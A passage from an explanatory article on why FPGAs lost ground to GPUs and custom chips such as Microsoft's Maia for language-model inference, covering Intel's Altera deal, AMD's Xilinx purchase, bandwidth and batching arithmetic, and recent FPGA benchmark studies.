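Five of the eight authors worked at Intel, and several choices in the comparison favored the NX. Nvidia's library for these networks didn't support 8-bit arithmetic, so the GPUs had to use longer numbers, which at least halve the T4's peak speed. The weights of every network fit in the FPGA's 16 megabytes of on-chip memory. The NX was only about as fast as the T4 at multiplying square matrices, which suits GPUs better. The results are good evidence that an FPGA could beat GPUs of its time on small networks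 with few simultaneous requests, but they don't extend to models too large for the chip.

EE Journal saw the NX as Intel's attempt to keep Nvidia out of the data center. It also noted that building an optimized FPGA accelerator had traditionally required an expert team and a lot of time.

### Intel's forecast for FPGAs in servers

Intel announced in June 2015 that it would buy Altera for $54 a share, or about $16.7 billion in cash, and completed the purchase that December. Altera had about 40% of the FPGA market, according to eWeek's *Intel Completes $16.7 Billion Altera Deal*, and Microsoft was already using its chips in Bing. Intel planned to sell FPGAs in the same package as its Xeon server processors and later to combine the two on one chip.

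Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, justified the price by forecasting that a third of cloud-server nodes "may use these FPGA-processors" by 2020, according to Tech Design Forum's *Server, IoT acceleration on Intel’s mind in Altera buy*. Other reports gave broader forecasts of 30% of data center servers (Fortune, 2015) and a third of cloud workloads (eWeek). A share of servers is different from a share of workloads, because an FPGA may do only a small part of its server's work. The Next Platform's *Altera Points To The FPGA Writing On The Wall* reported that the estimate raised eyebrows at the time.

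Microsoft came closest to fulfilling that forecast, but its FPGAs were on separate boards and largely handled network traffic. Intel's sales show no similar change across the industry. Its FPGA revenue from all markets, including telecoms and industrial equipment, was about $1.9 billion in 2020, roughly the same as Altera's in 2014, before Intel bought it. Intel's data center group took in about $26 billion in 2020. Revenue doesn't measure how many servers had FPGAs, and Xilinx sold them too, but if a third of cloud servers had adopted Intel's combined chips, its FPGA sales should have grown.

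### What AMD wanted from Xilinx

AMD agreed to buy Xilinx in October 2020 for $35 billion in stock. The deal gave Xilinx's shareholders a fixed number of AMD shares, so its value rose with AMD's share price and was about $49 billion when it closed on February 14, 2022. AMD wanted to offer CPUs, GPUs and FPGAs together, and to reach Xilinx's customers in telecoms, cars, factories and defense.

China's competition regulator approved AMD's purchase of Xilinx in January 2022 with conditions. AMD may not force Chinese customers to buy its processors and Xilinx's FPGAs together, and must keep supplying those customers on fair terms. It must also keep the FPGAs compatible with Arm-based processors and allow both companies' chips to work with competitors' products.

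Xilinx's AI Engine reached consumers in AMD's Ryzen AI laptop chips, without the FPGA around it. These chips contain a neural processing unit (NPU), a section designed to run neural networks at low power, which Taka describes as an evolution of the Versal array. It has the same kind of grid of vector processors with local memory, but no programmable logic. On a Versal chip, that logic can store data for the engines and rearrange it however a network requires. The NPU does these jobs with fixed memory blocks and data-moving circuits, which software can control but not rewire.

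The first generation, XDNA, has 20 engines and a peak of 10 TOPS, while XDNA2 has 32 engines and a peak of 50 TOPS. Taka's programs for multiplying 8-bit matrices reached 6.76 TOPS on XDNA and 38.05 TOPS on XDNA2, or 68% and 76% of those peaks. Like Brainwave, XDNA2 supports block floating point, and it groups the numbers in eights.

AMD reports most of the former Xilinx business in its embedded segment. The segment's revenue fell from $5.3 billion in 2023 to $3.6 billion in 2024, as customers used up chips they had bought during the earlier shortage. In 2025 it was about $3.5 billion, about a tenth of AMD's total. These figures include some of AMD's older embedded processors and many uses besides AI.

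### Altera leaves Intel

Altera's revenue fell even further, from about $2.9 billion in 2023 to $1.5 billion in 2024. In April 2025, Intel agreed to sell 51% of the company to Silver Lake, a US technology investment firm. The deal valued Altera at $8.75 billion, just over half of what Intel had paid ten years earlier. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, joined Silver Lake in the purchase. The sale closed in September 2025, and Intel kept the other 49%.

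A year later, on September 15, 2026, Altera announced that it had confidentially filed for an initial public offering in the United States. Filing confidentially lets regulators review a company's accounts before investors see them. KSL's *Silver Lake, Intel-backed Altera confidentially files for US IPO*, a Reuters report, said the offering could raise more than $2 billion and take place as early as 2026. Chen (2026), in *Altera confidentially files for US IPO*, linked the filing to renewed investor demand for chip and AI companies. The offering had not yet taken place in late October, when Altera announced a new range of chips called Agilex 2X.

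The range has four families, which Furrier (2026), in *Altera unveils Agilex 2X, betting on AI developers to expand programmable computing*, describes by their intended uses:

- Agilex 27 is for heavy data processing and radio signals, including beamforming, which aims a radio signal in a chosen direction.
- Agilex 25 is for high-resolution video, drones and sensors that need a fast response.
- Agilex 23 combines processors and programmable logic for robots, factory automation and cars.
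- Agilex 22 is for controlling motors and circuit boards, for security, and for connecting chips that use different interfaces.

Agilex 27 will come first, with engineering samples due in the second half of 2027. Altera claims the chip will deliver 1.8 times the performance per watt of Agilex 7. Customers can already start designs in Altera's software, which now includes an AI assistant called QuartusIQ. If the assistant works well, it could ease the shortage of FPGA expertise that made earlier chips hard to adopt.

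In these markets, a neural network is often one part of a larger machine. A robot, for instance, has to read its sensors, recognize objects and control its motors with little delay, and one FPGA can do all three. Altera also sells to data centers, where its chips can move data and manage hardware around the processors that run the main AI models. Raghib Hussain, Altera's chief executive, told Furrier that "AI is going to force a redesign of every equipment out there." Altera is preparing to go public, and Intel's prediction for 2020 is another reason to treat his sales forecast with caution.

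## Why GPUs and custom chips took most of the work

In 2020, the CSET report still described inference as the usual use of FPGAs in AI. Large language models soon made FPGAs much harder to justify for inference. The models are too big for the on-chip memory that made Brainwave fast, and they arrived as GPUs were gaining faster arithmetic and better software. Demand then grew so much that Microsoft and other large buyers could afford to design their own chips.

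### Models that no longer fit on the chip

A language model with 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards, takes up 3.5 gigabytes at four bits per weight. Microsoft's Stratix 10 could hold 30 megabytes in on-chip memory, so pinning the whole model there would take about 117 of them. Brainwave could spread a network over several FPGAs, but a company running this model would be buying 117 large chips mainly for their memory.

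The alternative is to keep the weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips beside the processor. A language model writes its answer one token, or word fragment, at a time. At batch 1, the chip normally has to read all the weights for every token, which limits its speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

*FlexLLM* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) lists a peak bandwidth of 820 gigabytes a second for AMD's Alveo V80, a current FPGA card with HBM, and 1,935 for Nvidia's A100 GPU. The limit for the 7-billion-weight model is therefore 820 ÷ 3.5 = 234 tokens a second on the FPGA and 1,935 ÷ 3.5 = 553 on the GPU. The A100 dates from 2020, and newer AI chips are much further ahead. Microsoft's own Maia 200 chip reads 7,000 gigabytes a second (Microsoft, *Maia 200*), so its limit is 2,000 tokens a second.

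Real designs fall short of these limits. *SwiftKV* (2026) reports 81.5 tokens a second for Llama-2-7B with 4-bit weights on an Alveo U55C, an older FPGA card with 460 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. That is 62% of the card's limit of 131 tokens a second.

Supporters of FPGAs reply that GPUs waste more of their memory bandwidth, while an engineer can design an FPGA's circuits around its memory. A V80 using all of its bandwidth would move data faster than an A100 using less than 42% of its own, but a Maia 200 would be slower than the V80 only if it used less than 12%.

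Pinning has continued on custom chips. The start-up Taalas built Meta's Llama 3.1 8B into the circuits of its HC1 chip, which generates up to 17,000 tokens a second, according to CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator delivers up to 17,000 tokens/s* (2026). Unlike an FPGA, the HC1 can't be reprogrammed for another model, which would need another version of the chip.

### Faster arithmetic and smaller numbers

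GPU makers added fixed circuits for multiplying matrices, as Altera did with its tensor blocks, but with far more total capacity. *LUT-LLM* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) put the V80 FPGA's peak at 25 trillion 8-bit operations a second at the clock speed its design reached. The A100 GPU's peak is 624 trillion.

This matters most while a model reads its prompt. The chip can process all of the prompt's tokens together and use each weight many times, so arithmetic limits its speed. In *SymbolicLight V2* (2026), an Alveo U50C took 424.6 milliseconds to read a 256-token prompt one token at a time. Nvidia's RTX 5090 read it as a batch and produced its first token after 3.25 milliseconds.

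FPGAs had also been ahead in number formats, but GPUs caught up as they moved from 16-bit to 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers. The FPGA's remaining advantage is that an engineer can add a format invented after the chip was made. In *Cruella*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this at HyperAccel, a South Korean chip start-up.

Developers now release some models with most of their weights in MXFP4, the 4-bit Microscaling format. The numbers that these weights multiply usually stay at 16 bits, because they vary too widely for four bits. GPUs with MXFP4 circuits need both numbers in a low-precision format, so they first convert the weights. Yang and colleagues designed a circuit that multiplies a 4-bit weight by a 16-bit number directly, and loaded it onto a U55C card. The card generated tokens 1.15 to 1.87 times as fast as it did with 16-bit weights.

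Most of that gain comes from reading fewer bytes, and a GPU can get it through software. Nvidia's A40 came out three years before MXFP4 became a standard, but it stored the weights in that format and converted them just before each multiplication. With short texts, it was on average 2.7 times as fast as the FPGA.

### Batches that form as requests arrive

Microsoft's engineers had argued that a live service couldn't wait to collect a batch of 32 requests. That was reasonable for networks that finished in a few milliseconds, but a language model may need hundreds of steps to write a reply, so requests from different users overlap anyway. Serving software now forms a new batch at each step, so finished requests leave and new ones can join without waiting for the whole batch to finish.

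The table shows the estimated effect for the 7-billion-weight model, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and perfect use of each chip. Each token takes about 14 billion operations, or two per weight.

| | Alveo V80 | Nvidia A100 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to read all the weights | 4.3 ms | 1.8 ms |
| Time for one token's arithmetic | 0.56 ms | 0.022 ms |
| Requests that can share a read before arithmetic is the limit | 8 | 80 |
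| Most tokens per second at batch 1 | 234 | 553 |
| Most tokens per second at any batch size | 1,800 | 45,000 |

Batching increases the GPU's lead from 2.4 times to 25 times. With up to about 80 requests in a batch, each user still gets tokens as quickly as if they had the GPU to themselves.

The estimate leaves out the KV cache, the data a model stores about the earlier tokens in each conversation. Requests can't share it, so long conversations reduce the benefit of batching. Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025), in *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks*, also warn that queues can further delay the slowest responses.

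Some researchers have tried using FPGAs alongside GPUs. In *Understand and Accelerate Memory Processing Pipeline for Large Language Model Inference* (2026), an FPGA handled memory-heavy tasks such as finding relevant documents. The baseline used 1.07 to 1.21 times as much energy as the combined system when the model drew on retrieved documents, and 1.11 to 1.61 times as much with methods that attend to only part of a long text.

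Some customers will still pay for very fast replies to single requests, which Brainwave was originally designed to provide. Nvidia now offers them a custom chip too. Nvidia says its Groq 3 LPX system links 256 of these chips and works alongside its GPUs.

### Hardware projects against software updates

Existing GPUs have become much faster without hardware changes. In work by He and colleagues, better attention software and smaller weights raised an A100's throughput on Llama 2 7B by 2.38 times and its energy efficiency by 3.27 times. The GPU was then 2 to 6.37 times as fast as leading FPGA designs and had similar or better energy efficiency.

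Comparable changes to an FPGA can require a long hardware project. Zhang and colleagues write that a language-model accelerator written in a hardware description language can exceed 100,000 lines of code. Developing an accelerator often takes one to two years, while new models appear every few months.

A design change may not fit on an FPGA even when the chip has free space. The design by Yang and colleagues used only 33% of its FPGA's lookup tables and 26% of its DSP blocks, but the design tools could not find routes for the wires of a full-width vector unit, which handles work such as normalization. The team had to halve the unit's width, which slowed some models.

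FPGA advocates mainly point to better tools as the way to shorten development. Zhang and colleagues wrote a library of adjustable parts in C++, then used it to build a complete accelerator for Llama 3.2 1B in under two months, with about 1,000 lines of new code. AI assistants such as Altera's QuartusIQ could speed up coding further. But engineers still have to wait for the tools to place and route each version, and AI also helps people write GPU software, so it may not do much to narrow the gap in development time.

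### Enough demand for a custom chip

Microsoft now buys AI chips in quantities far above any plausible break-even point for a custom design. It announced its first in-house AI accelerator, Maia 100, in November 2023. Maia 200, its first chip specifically for inference, the work Brainwave had done, followed in January 2026. Microsoft says Maia 200 gives 30% more performance per dollar than the newest hardware it was already using.

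Microsoft announced Maia 300 in October 2026. *Microsoft builds Maia 300 for inference* (Peddie, 2026) reports that each chip has 288 gigabytes of HBM and reads it at 18,000 gigabytes a second, 22 times as fast as the V80. Microsoft will start installing it in 2027 and intends to make it the main inference system for its own products.

*Microsoft Plans Maia 300 AI Chip Push Against Nvidia* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in August that Microsoft wanted manufacturing capacity for more than 300,000 Maia 300 chips in 2027. By October the plan was for more than a million, according to *Microsoft Maia 300 chip to reduce dependence on Nvidia* (Kitson, 2026). A hypothetical design cost of $1 billion would add about $3,300 to the cost of each chip at the lower volume and $1,000 at the higher one.

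A company that can afford three generations of custom chips in three years has less need for an FPGA, which it can reconfigure. The usual objection to custom chips is that AI changes faster than they do. Microsoft ran into this problem with its own number formats, MX6 and MX9, which it dropped from Maia 200 in favor of standard ones, according to NAND Research's *Microsoft Azure Maia 200*.

Peddie notes that Microsoft hasn't said what share of its AI work the Maia chips will do, so it is still unclear how far they will replace GPUs. Microsoft claims that Maia produces 40% more tokens per megawatt than GPU systems, but practitioners have questioned that figure, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026).

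### Recent tests that favor FPGAs

Several recent studies nevertheless found that FPGAs outperformed GPUs on language models, especially in energy use. The table gives the FPGA's results as multiples of the GPU's.

| Study | FPGA and model | GPU and its number format | Tokens per second | Tokens per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | U55C, six models of 1 to 20 billion weights | A40, MXFP4 weights | 0.4 | 1.75 |
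| Zhang and colleagues | U280, Llama 3.2 1B | A100, 16-bit | 1.64 | 3.14 |
| He and colleagues | V80, Qwen3 1.7B | A100, 4-bit to 16-bit weights | 1.10 to 1.46 | 3.05 to 5.94 |
| *SymbolicLight V2* | U50C, an experimental model | RTX 5090, 32-bit | 1.28 | 7.4 |

The U55C generated 36.8 tokens a second on Llama 3.1 8B, using about 1.8 joules per token. The experimental model on the U50C ran at 518 tokens a second and 0.055 joules per token, including the time to read a 32-token prompt.

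Part of the FPGAs' lead came from number formats. Zhang and colleagues used 4-bit weights on the FPGA and 16-bit weights on the GPU, so the GPU had to read about four times as many bytes. In *SymbolicLight V2*, the GPU used less energy with numbers that had fewer bits, but ran more slowly.

A stronger comparison, by He and colleagues, tested an FPGA design against well-tuned software on the A100. The design replaces most multiplications with table lookups. It matches each pair of input numbers to the nearest of 64 standard pairs, matches each pair of weights to the nearest of 16, and looks up the sum of their products in a precomputed table. For example, it might treat the inputs (6, 3) as (6, 2). With weights of (1, 3), the table then gives 6 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 12 instead of the exact 15. Such errors lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, from 33.1% to 30.8%.

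The FPGA was 1.46 times as fast as the GPU when the GPU used 16-bit weights, but only 1.10 times as fast when the GPU used 4-bit weights. Small models also leave much of a GPU's bandwidth unused. For a model with 32 billion weights, He and colleagues estimated that their design would run at only 0.8 times the speed of an A100 using 4-bit weights.

The A40 and A100 date from 2020. The RTX 5090 is the only recent GPU in the table, and 32-bit was not its most efficient setting.

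Batch size matters even more. These designs generate text for one request at a time, which suits a GPU least. The A40 in the HyperAccel test drew 4.7 times as much power as the FPGA and was 2.7 times as fast, so it used about 1.75 times the energy per token. If it had served two requests together, each read of the weights would have produced two tokens, which could have nearly halved its energy per token and erased the FPGA's advantage. The FPGA could process batches too, but Yang and colleagues had given it only enough arithmetic hardware for one request. The results are therefore most relevant to a robot or a personal device with a single user.

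### Start-ups that moved on from FPGAs

Positron, a start-up in Nevada, also sold FPGAs for data centers. Its Atlas server runs language models on eight Agilex 7 FPGAs with HBM. Positron released it 15 months after the company was founded, with $12.5 million in seed money, and named Cloudflare among its first customers.

Positron claims 3.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's H100 and up to 66% lower power use, according to VentureBeat's *Positron believes it has found the secret to take on Nvidia*. It also says Atlas uses 93% of its memory bandwidth, compared with 10% to 30% for GPUs. The GPU figure looks low for well-tuned software, since Yang and colleagues measured 70% to 76% on the A40 for models with 3 and 8 billion weights.

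Positron is now designing its own chip, Asimov. eeNews Europe's *Positron raises $23.5m for FPGA-based sustainable AI* reported that the chip was meant to cost less and use less power than the eight FPGAs, and was expected on the market in 2026. Positron later raised another $230 million and moved the start of production to early 2027, according to IBS Electronics' *Positron AI raises $230M for memory first inference*.

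HyperAccel similarly used Alveo U55C FPGA cards in its Orion servers, as AMD's *HyperAccel Case Study* describes, then designed a 4-nanometer chip called Bertha. TechRadar's *Too little, too late?* gave early 2026 as the target for mass production. HyperAccel's engineers still use the U55C to test ideas, including the MXFP4 circuit they described in November 2026.

### Where FPGAs still have the advantage

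FPGAs remain a good choice when a small network has to respond within microseconds. The million-weight layer described at the start takes about four microseconds, so a machine with a 20-microsecond deadline could run five such layers in a row. The timing is also predictable, because data moves through the circuits in a fixed sequence. Xu and colleagues caution that a design can lose this predictability if it often fetches data from external memory.

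An FPGA's direct links to sensors and networks help too, and replacing several chips with one FPGA saves space and power, as DigiKey's *How to Deploy Edge AI on FPGAs with Familiar Tools* points out. Altera (2026) is targeting these uses with a compiler that lays out a trained model directly on the chip, for robots and other real-time machines.

Small production runs, such as a few thousand medical scanners, favor FPGAs for the same reason that large ones favor Maia.

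Finally, chip designers use FPGAs as prototypes. They can load a planned processor onto an FPGA, run real software on it, and fix mistakes before paying a factory to make the chip. Positron and HyperAccel also built products around their FPGA prototypes. Positron intends to keep developing each design on an FPGA before making a custom chip, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Positron jumps up to the big league investment circle*.
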